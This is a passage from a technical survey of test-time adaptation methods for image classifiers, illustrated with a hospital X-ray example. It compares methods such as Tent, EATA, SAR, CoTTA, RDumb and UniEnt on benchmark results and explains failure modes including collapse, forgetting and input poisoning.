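The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. For example, if g_m = (3, 1), g_s = (2, −1) and η = 0.01, the dot product is 5 and the main loss falls by about 0.05. If g_s = (−1, 2) instead, the dot product is −1 and the loss rises by about 0.01. Sun and colleagues proved that if the losses are smooth and convex with bounded gradients, and the dot product exceeds a positive threshold, a small enough step reduces the main loss.

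Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the relationship was also measured directly. Over the 75 versions of CIFAR-10-C, the correlation between the average dot product and the reduction in test error was 0.93 for the standard method and 0.89 for the online one. This is strong evidence that gradient agreement matters, but the hospital can't check for agreement in advance, because calculating g_m requires the correct labels.

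The task can also be too easy or impossible. On video frames, test-time training raised accuracy over the frozen network from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships and from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs, but accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Many of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation, and even people often cannot tell whether a picture of an airplane in the sky has been rotated. The correct orientation of a chest X-ray is more obvious, but a text marker in the corner could also reveal the rotation.

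Test-time training can also use tasks other than predicting rotation. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) hides parts of the image and trains the network to reconstruct them. Later work applies test-time training to language models.

Gradient agreement also helps to explain Tent. For scan A, which the network classified correctly, the slopes of the true loss and the entropy with respect to the score are 0.20 and 0.22, so a small step that lowers the entropy also lowers the true loss. For scan D, which it misclassified, the slopes are 0.80 and −0.22, so lowering the entropy raises the true loss. Entropy is a good auxiliary objective only when the agreements outweigh the conflicts over the whole batch.

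### Gains and losses in 75 conditions

The original experiments mostly reported averages, which can hide conditions where adaptation does harm. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) examined each of the 75 conditions in CIFAR-10-C separately in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. For every condition, they adapted a fresh copy of one standard network trained on clean images, using 10,000 images in batches of 200. They compared the frozen network with re-estimation alone, with Tent, and with their own version of EATA, which skips unreliable or redundant inputs and discourages large changes to the parameters.

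Mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions was as follows:

| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 86.90% | 81.34% | 74.92% | 67.64% | 56.49% |
| Re-estimation | 90.37% | 88.33% | 86.50% | 83.38% | 79.56% |
| Tent | 90.87% | 89.12% | 87.55% | 84.79% | 81.42% |
| EATA | 90.41% | 88.39% | 86.55% | 83.48% | 79.69% |

Tent gained 13.29 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.28 to 16.29. Re-estimation alone gained 12.17 points, so about 92% of Tent's improvement required no gradient steps. EATA gained 12.25 points.

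Guha Majumdar and Saha decline to rank the three methods because the confidence intervals overlap. This is probably too cautious about Tent, which had the highest average at every severity. Its advantage over re-estimation grew from 0.50 points at severity 1 to 1.86 at severity 5. The intervals are wide mainly because the corruptions differ so much. Every method faced the same 75 conditions, so comparing the methods condition by condition would remove most of that variation.

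Gains were largest where the frozen network did worst. Tent raised accuracy by an average of 27.95 points under noise and 15.42 under blur, but only 8.37 under digital corruptions and 5.10 under weather. In the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, the frozen network had 27.08% accuracy. Re-estimation raised this to 63.73% and Tent to 66.96%.

Each method also lowered accuracy in a few conditions, all of them mild changes in appearance. Tent lost accuracy in six conditions: the three lowest severities of brightness and the lowest severity of fog, contrast and defocus blur. The other two methods lost accuracy in the same six and under fog at severity 2. The frozen network was already at least 90% accurate in all of these conditions. The losses were small compared with the gains. At the lowest severity of brightness, Tent lost 1.14 points and re-estimation lost 0.79.

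This pattern matches the result on ImageNet-v2. When there is little shift to correct, statistics from 200 images are a noisier substitute for statistics from the whole training set. Tent then adds an unnecessary update. This implies that adapting every batch by default can make a hospital's predictions worse if most of its scans come from familiar equipment.

EATA's results differed from those of re-estimation by only 0.09 points on average, which suggests that it hardly updated the network. This may be because it was set to skip any input whose predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 with a running average of earlier predictions. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32, and less confident ones score higher, so EATA would skip nearly every input. The result is therefore weak evidence against filtering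 in general.

Guha Majumdar and Saha also varied the batch size, using six corruptions at severities 3 and 5. Re-estimation improved from 82.27% with batches of 32 images to 83.35% with 128 and 83.62% with 512. Over the same batch sizes, Tent rose from 83.82% to 85.06%, then fell to 84.77%. Larger batches give better statistics but leave Tent with fewer updates for the same number of images, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. In a further test, the networks kept adapting through 256 batches of changing corruptions, and none of the methods collapsed.

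These results come from one network and one dataset. CIFAR-10-C has the same number of images in each class, so the study did not test the one-class batches that ruin re-estimation in the scanner example.

### Transformers and larger training sets

Re-estimation depends on batch normalisation, which many newer networks do not use. Vision transformers usually have layer normalisation, which calculates μ and σ² across the features of each input separately, so they have no stored training statistics to replace, and one patient's scan does not affect how another's is normalised. Tent can still update γ and β, but any gain must come from minimising entropy.

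The entropy step's contribution is not always as small as it was in the 75-condition study. In *MixTTA*, Jung, Kim and Lee (2026) adapted a vision transformer to ImageNet-C at severity 5, and Tent raised average accuracy from the frozen network's 31.6% to 51.2%. But under frost, Tent reduced accuracy from 26.6% to 21.2%. That loss is far larger than any in the 75-condition study, and this time the frozen network was already doing badly.

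Results vary with the set-up. Han and colleagues' label-trained network was also a vision transformer, but its error on the same benchmark fell by only 4.8 points. Their network was more accurate before adaptation, they used a learning rate one tenth as large, and they adapted it to the corruptions one after another. Any of these could explain some of the difference.

Jung and colleagues argue that scales and shifts are too limited for many corruptions. Suppose a corruption adds half of feature 1 to feature 2. Undoing it means subtracting half of feature 1 from feature 2, but γ and β can only stretch or move each feature on its own. They measured how features vary together and found that these relationships changed more as corruption became more severe, especially in early layers. Their remedy is a small matrix that mixes features:

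y = γ ⊙ x̂ + (AB)ᵀx̂ + β

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature has its own scale. The matrices A and B are narrow, which keeps the number of new parameters low. The addition raised Tent's average from 51.2% to 55.2%, although accuracy fell under two of the three kinds of noise. Combined with DeYO, which minimises entropy more selectively, it reached 65.6%.

Training on far more data can remove the need for re-estimation, even in networks with batch normalisation. Schneider and colleagues tested networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Re-estimation lowered one network's mean corruption error from 51.7% to 51.6% but raised a larger network's from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues also found that re-estimation hurt performance after training on 300 million images, and they suspect those images already included similar corruptions.

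Some recent methods avoid both batch statistics and entropy. Hwang and colleagues calculate a fixed target for each class from the frozen classifier before any test data arrive, then pull the features of reliable-looking inputs towards the target for their predicted class. When ImageNet-C images arrived one at a time in shuffled order, the method gave a ResNet-50 an average accuracy of 49.6%, compared with 24.1% for Tent. Under fog, the figures were 59.0% and 1.5%. The method chooses each target using the network's own prediction, so a confident mistake can pull an input's features towards the wrong class.

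## How unsupervised updates fail

Updating a network without labels can make it worse than leaving it frozen, and the training loss may keep improving while this happens. The network can collapse, assigning the same few labels to nearly every input. Errors can accumulate, because wrong predictions from one update become the targets of the next. The network can also forget, losing accuracy on the data it originally handled well. Researchers have remedies for all of these problems, but they reduce accuracy, add computing time or both, and several only delay the decline.

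### Collapse

Tent minimises the entropy of a network's predictions, which is zero whenever the network is completely confident, even if it is wrong. A network that predicts pneumonia for every patient with complete confidence therefore has the same loss as an equally confident network that diagnoses every patient correctly, so minimising the loss does not favour the useful one.

A small class imbalance can push a network towards the useless solution of predicting the same class for every input. Take the two-class network with score z = γx̂ + β, and suppose that only β can change and that it starts at 0. A batch has six pneumonia scans with a score of 1 and four normal scans with a score of −1, so all ten predictions start out right. Each scan pushes β in the direction that makes its own prediction more confident. The six pneumonia scans outweigh the four normal ones, so β rises. Once β passes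 1, the normal scans are also classified as pneumonia, and they push β up too.

| β | Pneumonia scans' score | Normal scans' score | Average entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.58 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.35 | 60% |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.05 | 60% |

Tent also changes γ, which can pull the two groups apart instead. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) analysed a model with one normalisation layer and one linear layer, trained on Tent's loss. The model either settled at high accuracy or improved at first and then failed, depending on the noise in the data. The analysis also predicted that the weights would keep growing, and they did in an experiment with a full-sized network. However, the weights exploded only after accuracy had fallen, so their size gives no early warning.

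The network's internal features may give a better signal. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) attributes collapse partly to large, noisy gradients and partly to features losing their variety. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) measured that variety by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. In four of six cases where an adapted network became less accurate than the frozen one, effective rank had dropped sharply, for example by half. It declined only slightly in the other two.

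### Error accumulation and forgetting

Many methods train on pseudo-labels, which are the network's own predictions treated as correct answers. If a network misclassifies a hazy but healthy lung as pneumonia, training on that label makes the network more likely to classify similar scans as pneumonia, which adds more wrong pseudo-labels.

Sójka and colleagues write each update as the step that correct labels would have produced plus an error caused by wrong targets. The errors tend to grow because a bad update makes later targets worse. If the errors were independent, many of them would cancel out.

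A network can forget even when every target it trains on is right. After months of updates on grainy scans, it may have changed parameters that it needs for sharp ones. Maharana and colleagues point out that when an adapting network forgets, it loses the ability to generalise that engineers validated before deployment. The results of a hospital's acceptance tests would then no longer describe the network it is using.

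The failures often occur together. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran Tent on the ImageNet-C corruptions one after another without resetting the model's parameters. After the first three corruption types, accuracy fell rapidly towards zero on both the corrupted images and the clean originals.

### Skipping inputs and anchoring parameters

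Niu and colleagues' method, EATA, minimises entropy on selected inputs only. It skips inputs whose entropy E is above a threshold E₀, set at 40% of the maximum. With 1,000 classes, the maximum is ln 1000 ≈ 6.91 and the threshold is 2.76. Inputs below the threshold get a weight of exp(E₀ − E), so an entropy of 0.76 gives a weight of about 7.4 and an entropy of 2.66 gives about 1.1. EATA also skips inputs whose predicted probabilities are too similar to a running average of earlier ones, since they would add little new information.

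Niu and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.05 for ImageNet but 0.4 for CIFAR-10, so the 0.05 that Guha Majumdar and Saha used on CIFAR-10 was much stricter than the original setting.

To limit forgetting, EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original parameters:

penalty = λ × Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_i,original)²

Here ω_i measures how important parameter i was to the original task, using the average squared slope of the classification loss with respect to that parameter. If λ is 2,000, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.2 when ω_i is 0.01, but only 0.002 when ω_i is 0.0001. The network can therefore adapt mostly through parameters that mattered little to the original task.

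On ImageNet-C's harshest Gaussian noise, the entropy filter reduced Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7% and the number of images used for updates from 50,000 to 26,694. Adding the similarity filter brought these figures down to 65.0% and 19,121. Running time fell much less, from 113 seconds with Tent to 102 with EATA, partly because the selected images had to go through the network twice, once for the selection and again for the update.

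Calculating ω requires unlabelled inputs that resemble the training data. Niu and colleagues used 2,000, though 300 were enough for stable results. They suggest finding these inputs with an out-of-distribution detector, which makes this way of adapting depend on detection.

The anchor also slows adaptation. When Press and colleagues joined the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions into one sequence, EATA scored 41.8% with the anchor and 43.8% without it. On a sequence ten times as long, at medium difficulty, it scored 35.4% with the anchor and only 1.1% without it. Even with the anchor, EATA can do worse than a network that does not adapt. With a vision transformer on the longer sequence, it scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the frozen network, and a stronger penalty did not help. One likely weakness is that the entropy filter does not remove confident mistakes, and minimising entropy produces more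 of them.

### Flat minima and emergency recovery

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) introduced SAR, which optimizes for parameters where entropy is low and stays low under small changes. Suppose one setting of the parameters has an entropy of 0.10 that jumps to 0.60 after a tiny change, while another has an entropy of 0.15 that rises only to 0.20. Tent would select the first setting, while SAR would select the second because a single noisy update does less damage there.

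For each batch, SAR does the following:

1. Skip inputs with high entropy.
2. Find the nearby parameters at which the remaining inputs have the highest entropy.
3. Calculate the gradient there, and use it to update the current parameters.
4. Keep a running average of entropy. If it falls below a set level, restore the original parameters.

Step 4 uses very low entropy as a sign of collapse. It can restore a network that predicts one class for everything, but it also discards all useful adaptation. It may fail to detect a network that makes many different mistakes with moderate confidence. Steps 2 and 3 need an extra gradient calculation, which roughly doubles the computation per update.

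Sójka and colleagues tested SAR on 20 passes through ImageNet-C, where it averaged 39.9% accuracy, compared with 11.1% for Tent and 18.0% for the frozen network. On the longer sequence from *RDumb*, SAR scored 22.3%. The frozen network scored 16.8%, but re-estimating normalisation statistics alone scored 27.3%, so SAR's gradient steps lowered accuracy overall. These networks used batch normalisation, which SAR's designers advise against, so the results may understate what SAR can do.

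*Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR with two penalties on the features, intended to preserve their variety.

### Averaged teachers

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA, which keeps two copies of the network. The student learns from each batch, and the teacher supplies the targets. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's:

teacher_new = 0.999 × teacher_old + 0.001 × student

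One bad update therefore barely changes the targets. When confidence is low, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over 32 altered copies of the image. To limit forgetting, CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the student's weights to their original values at every update. Over 1,000 updates, each weight has about a 63% chance of being restored at least once.

The averaging delays error accumulation without stopping it. Without restoration, the original parameters make up 0.999ⁿ of the teacher after n updates, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their mistakes. In tests by Sójka and colleagues, CoTTA scored 82.2% over one pass through CIFAR-10-C but averaged 56.0% over 20 passes, slightly below the frozen network's 56.5%. They used one altered copy instead of 32 to save time. Using all 32 gave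 higher accuracy on this dataset, but CoTTA still eventually fell below the frozen network.

Random restoration did not reliably help either. Across four long benchmarks, CoTTA averaged 51.2% with the usual restoration rate and 52.4% without restoration.

Sójka and colleagues suggest never updating the teacher. Its targets may still be wrong, but they cannot get worse as the student changes. This raised CoTTA's average accuracy over 20 passes of CIFAR-10-C from 56.0% to 68.3%, but lowered its accuracy on a single pass from 82.2% to 68.6%. On 20 passes of ImageNet-C, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 35.4%. A fixed teacher is safer for a network that will run for an unknown length of time, but it loses much of CoTTA's benefit when CoTTA works well.

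### Periodic resetting

RDumb, a much simpler method, uses EATA's filters without the anchor and resets all adapted parameters to their original values every 1,000 updates, so errors can't accumulate for longer than that.

Press and colleagues tested it on the joined ImageNet-C sequence and on their own benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each CCC run contains 7.5 million images. Every image has two corruptions, one fading while the other grows, and the combinations keep the difficulty roughly constant. These are the average accuracies of a ResNet-50:

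| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

RDumb had the highest score in every column. CoTTA looked safe on the joined ImageNet-C sequence, but that test was too short to show its decline. On CCC, it did worse than the frozen network at all three difficulty levels.

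Resetting loses little accuracy in these tests because the network adapts quickly. On separate corruptions, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined slowly. The interval also does not need to be exact. Accuracy on the tuning data was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000, and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

Even so, Sójka and colleagues observed a significant drop in accuracy right after each reset. A hospital with a permanently different scanner would have that drop after every reset, and patients scanned just afterwards would get worse predictions. Resetting also doesn't guarantee an improvement. One transformer on the hard version of CCC scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% when frozen. But any more elaborate method for long deployments should at least beat RDumb, and most of the methods here did not.

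### Why one long run stayed stable

Tent's results without resets seem contradictory. In the 75-condition study, it showed no decline over 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C. But in Li and Shelhamer's benchmark, it scored 9.6% on ImageNet-C, while the frozen network scored 18.2%.

The length of the run probably explains much of the difference. Sójka and colleagues tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C with the same type of network, optimiser and learning rate as Guha Majumdar and Saha. One pass through the 15 corruptions took about 2,350 updates, nine times as many as the 256-batch run. Tent scored 77.8% over that pass, far above the frozen network's 56.5% but already below the 79.2% from re-estimation alone. Over 20 passes it averaged 20.1%. Tent can therefore fail on CIFAR-10-C too, but 256 batches were too few to show it. A full pass through ImageNet-C at one severity takes about 11,700 updates with the batches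 of 64 that Li and Shelhamer used.

Whether Tent helps also depends on how severe the corruption is. Niu and colleagues mixed all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions together and ran Tent on 750,000 images at each of two severities. Its accuracy was 41.5% at severity 3, compared with 39.8% for the frozen network, but only 2.3% at severity 5, compared with 18.0%. The network and the number of images were the same, but the frozen network was wrong on 82% of the images at severity 5, so many more of the predictions that Tent reinforced were mistakes. The 256-batch run started from a much higher accuracy and used only six of the 15 corruptions.

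ImageNet also has 1,000 classes instead of ten, and the ImageNet experiments used other networks and learning rates. These differences could also contribute, but no experiment here varies them one at a time. The order of the corruptions has some effect. Over ten orderings of the joined ImageNet-C sequence, Tent's result was 15.6%, with a spread of 3.5 points either way.

For a hospital, the practical lesson is that a successful week-long trial is weak evidence about a year of continuous updates.

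### Gains under equal conditions

Some reported gains also shrink when researchers test every method in the same way. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examined adaptation for vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with a short text description of each class. It found that most studies had copied baseline results from earlier papers, which might have used different model files or descriptions.

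The comparison covers 15 methods, all rerun on 15 datasets with the same models, text, and image alterations. Eight adapt to each image separately and then discard the change. The other seven carry information from one image to the next. TPT, an early single-image method, adjusts the text description until altered copies of the image give a confident combined prediction. The table compares TPT's average accuracy with the best later result in each column. SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss.

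| | CLIP, 10 specialised datasets | CLIP, 5 ImageNet datasets | SigLIP, 10 specialised datasets | SigLIP, 5 ImageNet datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.84% | 44.19% | 73.89% | 69.01% |
| TPT | 57.80% | 47.21% | 74.12% | 69.87% |
| Best later single-image method | 57.37% | 47.47% | 73.78% | 73.47% |
| Best method that carries information over | 59.38% | 48.07% | Not tested | Not tested |

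Choosing the best later method separately for each column favours these methods, but they still beat TPT by at most 1.6 points on CLIP. The exception is SigLIP on the ImageNet datasets, where a method called ZERO beat TPT by 3.6 points. But on the specialised datasets, ZERO scored 71.41%, about 2.5 points below SigLIP with no adaptation. Sheng and colleagues' phrase "limited gains" fits the CLIP results, but the SigLIP results depend much more on the dataset.

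They also found that higher accuracy often came with worse performance on other measures, including how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy and how well it resisted images designed to mislead it.

### Charging for time

Discarding each update prevents errors from accumulating, but it can be very slow. Sójka and colleagues found that MEMO, which adapts to each image separately, took 508 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images, compared with 3.4 seconds for the frozen network and about 41 for CoTTA. Ordinary benchmarks don't account for this delay, because each method receives the next batch only after it finishes the current one.

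Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, charge methods for their time in three ways:

- **Hard deadlines.** Batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the system misses some if it is too slow. The score is the share of batches it answers multiplied by its accuracy on them.
- **Impatient users.** Every batch gets an answer, but a correct answer is worth less the later it arrives.
- **A fixed budget.** The system can adapt until it has used up its allowance of extra time. After that it can only make predictions.

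If batches arrive every 100 milliseconds and a method needs 250 milliseconds for each, it can process only 40% of them. If its accuracy on those is 40%, its score is 0.4 × 40% = 16%, which is worse than a fast frozen network with 18% accuracy.

Sreeram and colleagues tested 11 methods in more than 750 timed evaluations. Their main experiment compared nine of them on ImageNet-C, with 16 time limits for each of the 15 corruptions, for a total of 240 evaluations. CMF won on most corruptions when there were no time limits, but it lost in 211 of the 240 timed evaluations. The winner in those evaluations varied with the corruption and the type of limit.

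These results matter most for robots, cameras and interactive apps. A hospital that can wait a minute for each X-ray could reasonably choose a slower method. *Tempora*'s main test applied each corruption separately, so a good score does not show that a method would remain stable for months.

### Poisoning

When a network learns from its inputs, whoever supplies them gains some control over its predictions. If several hospitals share an adapting classifier, scans from one hospital can change the predictions another receives. An attacker could poison the updates with specially designed inputs, without access to the other hospitals' data.

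Earlier attacks were often easy to notice because they reduced accuracy across all inputs or made one label suspiciously common. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) showed that an attack can be much more selective. In tests on corrupted images, about 90% of the inputs carrying a mark chosen by the attacker received the label the attacker wanted. Predictions for other inputs stayed statistically close to normal, so an operator who monitored only how often each label appeared would probably miss the attack. The attacker needed a copy of the original network, which is realistic when the network is public, but did not need to know which adaptation method the service used.

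Defences are not yet adequate. The attack still worked against the existing defences that Nguyen and Nguyen tried. Periodically resetting the network would limit how long a harmful update lasts, but this attack affects inputs in the same batch, before a reset could help. A service could keep outsiders' scans out of the updates by adapting a separate copy of the network for each hospital. But each copy would have fewer scans to learn from, and a malicious or compromised source within the hospital could still influence it.

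A frozen network with fixed normalisation statistics does not have this weakness, because one scan cannot change the prediction for another.

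## Adapting to some inputs while rejecting others

A network is usually less confident about inputs from classes it never learned, so low confidence can help detect them. Tent makes a network more confident about every input, which can improve its answers for known classes but make unknown ones harder to detect. Open-set adaptation tries to avoid this problem by adapting only to inputs that seem to belong to known classes. It works fairly well when the unknown classes look very different from the known ones, but much less well when they look similar.

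### How adaptation hides unknown classes

Suppose a classifier labels both a pneumonia scan and a COVID-19 scan as pneumonia, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.80. With a threshold of 0.90, the hospital refers only the COVID-19 scan. If adaptation raises the confidences to 0.99 and 0.93, the classifier answers both. The ranking is the same, so AUROC does not change, and with a higher threshold the hospital could again refer only the COVID-19 scan. But if the COVID-19 scan's confidence rises to 0.995, no threshold can flag it without also flagging the pneumonia scan.

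Entropy minimisation makes this more likely because confident predictions already have low entropy and produce small gradients. In the two-class network used earlier, the gradient for β has a magnitude of 0.07 for a known scan with a score of 4, and 0.20 for an unknown scan with a score of 1. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, measured the same effect in CLIP, where unknown-class images often produced gradients about ten times as large as those from known-class images.

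In *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024) point to the normalisation layers as another cause. Unknown inputs also enter these layers' batch averages, so the network adjusts to a mixture of known and unknown images.

Confidence can become misleading even when all inputs belong to known classes. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), the mismatch between confidence and accuracy tripled after Tent adapted a network to CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise.

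### Splitting each batch

Li and Shelhamer measured both accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones during adaptation. Half of each batch of 200 images came from CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, and the other half were photographs of house numbers with the same corruption. They reset the network before each new corruption. Tent raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.74% to 85.26%, but AUROC for detecting the house numbers fell from 77.89% to 70.02%.

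Gao and colleagues designed UniEnt to prevent this loss. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Run every input through a frozen copy of the original network and compare its features with a reference direction for each class. The weights of the final layer supply these directions, so UniEnt needs no training data.
2. Take each input's highest cosine similarity and fit two bell curves to these scores. Presume that inputs in the higher curve are known and the rest are unknown.
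3. Update the scales and shifts to minimise

L = H_known − λ₁ H_unknown − λ₂ H(p̄)

H_known and H_unknown are the average entropies of the two groups. Because H_unknown has a minus sign, training pushes the predictions for the presumed unknowns towards equal probabilities for all classes. The last term is the entropy of p̄, the average prediction over the whole batch. It discourages collapse, because a network that gave every input the same label would have a low H(p̄).

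A variant called UniEnt+ gives less weight to inputs that are not clearly known or unknown. If π is the probability that an input belongs to the higher curve, its entropy gets a weight of π − λ₁(1 − π). With λ₁ = 1, an input with π = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.90 and one with π = 0.55 gets only 0.10, whereas UniEnt would treat both as fully known.

These are Li and Shelhamer's results with house numbers as the unknown classes. OSTTA skips inputs on which the model's confidence drops after an update, and SoTTA adapts only to inputs on which the model is very confident. The last column is the share of unknown images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones.

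| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | Unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 81.74% | 77.89% | 79.46% |
| Tent | 85.26% | 70.02% | 82.73% |
| SoTTA | 86.28% | 68.13% | 88.76% |
| OSTTA | 85.13% | 74.48% | 79.86% |
| SAR | 85.46% | 80.91% | 75.17% |
| UniEnt | 84.64% | 87.22% | 61.34% |

SoTTA had the highest accuracy but the lowest AUROC, so ranking the methods by accuracy alone would have put the worst detector first. UniEnt's accuracy was 0.62 points lower than Tent's, but its AUROC was 17 points higher. UniEnt still accepted most of the house numbers at this threshold.

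Gao and colleagues tested the parts of UniEnt separately, in a longer run without resets. Tent reached an accuracy of 79.38% and an AUROC of 65.39%. Minimising entropy only on the images presumed known raised these to 85.04% and 81.80%. Also increasing entropy on the images presumed unknown raised AUROC to 92.28% but lowered accuracy to 84.31%. Leaving out suspicious inputs helped both tasks, so the conflict between them comes mainly from increasing the entropy of those inputs.

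### The price of a threshold

The accuracies in the table are calculated as if the network classified every known image. A real detector also rejects some known images, and Li and Shelhamer counted each of these rejections as a mistake. They chose the entropy threshold that gave the best average of accuracy on known images and rejection rate on unknown ones. With that threshold, UniEnt rejected 89.54% of the house numbers, but its accuracy on known images fell from 84.65% to 65.22%. Tent rejected 59.79% of the house numbers, and its accuracy on known images was 70.19%. When Li and Shelhamer chose the threshold for accuracy on known images alone, the methods rejected almost no unknown images.

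The same thresholds also worked best on four other corruptions, which suggests that engineers could set them before deployment. But balancing adaptation and rejection requires examples of unknown classes, which hospitals usually lack.

Each method's own filter was also unreliable. SAR's entropy filter caught only 8.96% of the house numbers. UniEnt's split caught 77.04%, so UniEnt treated nearly a quarter of them as known and trained the network to be more confident about them.

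### When the split is wrong

Cao and colleagues compared a perfect split of known and unknown images with a realistic one. For the perfect split, they told Tent which images were known. They used CLIP, treated the CIFAR-10 classes as known, and averaged the results over four sets of unknown images. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if either of the other two figures is low.

| Images used for updates | Known images classified correctly | Unknown images rejected | Harmonic mean |
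|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 82.64% | 91.07% | 86.47% |
| Known images only | 90.28% | 88.81% | 89.34% |
| Images that passed a confidence filter | 88.69% | 70.19% | 77.78% |
| All images | 84.76% | 59.91% | 69.41% |

With a perfect split, adapting was better overall than staying frozen. With the realistic filter it was clearly worse, even though classification still improved.

Better thresholds cannot fix this. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, tried every possible entropy threshold and used the correct answers to choose the best. With that threshold, 75.98% of images were correctly sorted as known or unknown on CIFAR-10-C, and 67.08% on ImageNet-C. At the CIFAR-10-C rate, about 48 images in a batch of 200 would get the wrong kind of update, which would make the model less confident on the known images among them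 and more confident on the unknown ones.

Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* that the entropies of known and unknown images overlap heavily, while similarity to the class directions separates them better. They also object to UniEnt's use of bell curves because the actual scores are lopsided. Their method instead picks the threshold that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible.

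Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, split known from unknown inputs by combining similarity with a measure of how little support the logits give to any class. When they replaced this split with UniEnt's and changed nothing else, the share of unknown inputs accepted rose from 20.58% to 25.90%, averaged over two benchmarks. The better split therefore gave a modest improvement on these tests.

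UniEnt can be less accurate than Tent when batches contain no unknown inputs. In Li and Shelhamer's tests on CIFAR-10-C alone, UniEnt's accuracy was 83.84% and Tent's was 87.93%. UniEnt probably did worse because it always fits two curves, so it treats some known images as unknown and makes the network less confident about them.

Cao and colleagues avoid most of these problems by freezing the classifier and training a separate detector on the frozen model's outputs. They add artificial noise images to the stream so that the detector still works when every real input is known. A wrong split cannot damage the frozen classifier, but the classifier also cannot improve, so this approach misses the gain shown in the second row of the table.

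### Room for "none of these"

Softmax always divides all of the probability among the known classes. Li and Shelhamer tried replacing it with a sigmoid for each class:

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_i))

For logits of −2, −1 and −3, softmax gives probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Applying a sigmoid to each logit gives 0.12, 0.27 and 0.05, a sign that the input may belong to none of the classes. Minimising the entropy of each sigmoid probability pushes values below 0.5 towards zero, so adaptation can make the rejection clearer.

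With this change, Tent's AUROC on the house numbers rose from 70.02% to 83.01%, while its accuracy fell only from 85.26% to 85.08%. The method needs no filter, but engineers have to retrain the final layer on the original data before release. Swapping the function without retraining reduced accuracy on clean images from 93.91% to 89.28%.

The detector must also use the right score. At the best thresholds, the sigmoid version of Tent rejected 79.67% of the house numbers when they were scored by highest probability, but only 60.70% when they were scored by entropy. This makes sense because a confident "none of these" has low entropy, just like a confident answer.

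COME, by Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, adds an explicit "I do not know" to entropy minimisation. For K classes, it calculates S = Σ exp(z_i) and then

b_i = (exp(z_i) − 1) / S and u = K / S

Each b_i is the belief in one class, u is the uncertainty, and together they sum to one. For the clear scan in the softmax example, with logits of 1, 4 and 0, the belief in pneumonia is 0.92 and u is 0.05. For the ambiguous scan, with logits of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, the highest belief is 0.28 and u is 0.36. COME minimises the entropy of the beliefs and u together, so the prediction for the ambiguous scan can move towards higher uncertainty. It also holds the length of the logit vector fixed during each update, which limits how confident the network can become about an input whose original prediction was uncertain.

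Most of the benefit came from fixing the length. On ImageNet-C, Tent's average accuracy was 52.8%. Adding only the "I do not know" option gave 52.7%, fixing only the length gave 60.9%, and doing both gave 61.2%. In tests that mostly included unknown classes, COME reduced Tent's false positive rate from 68.3% to 61.6%, compared with 66.3% for the frozen network. But when Hu and colleagues ran COME on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers, its AUROC was 75.34%, slightly below the frozen network's 77.89%.

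### Changing the angle instead of the length

ROSETTA, Zhao and colleagues' method, starts from how a classifier becomes more confident. Leaving out a constant, the logit for class i is

z_i = ‖w_i‖ ‖a‖ cos θ_i

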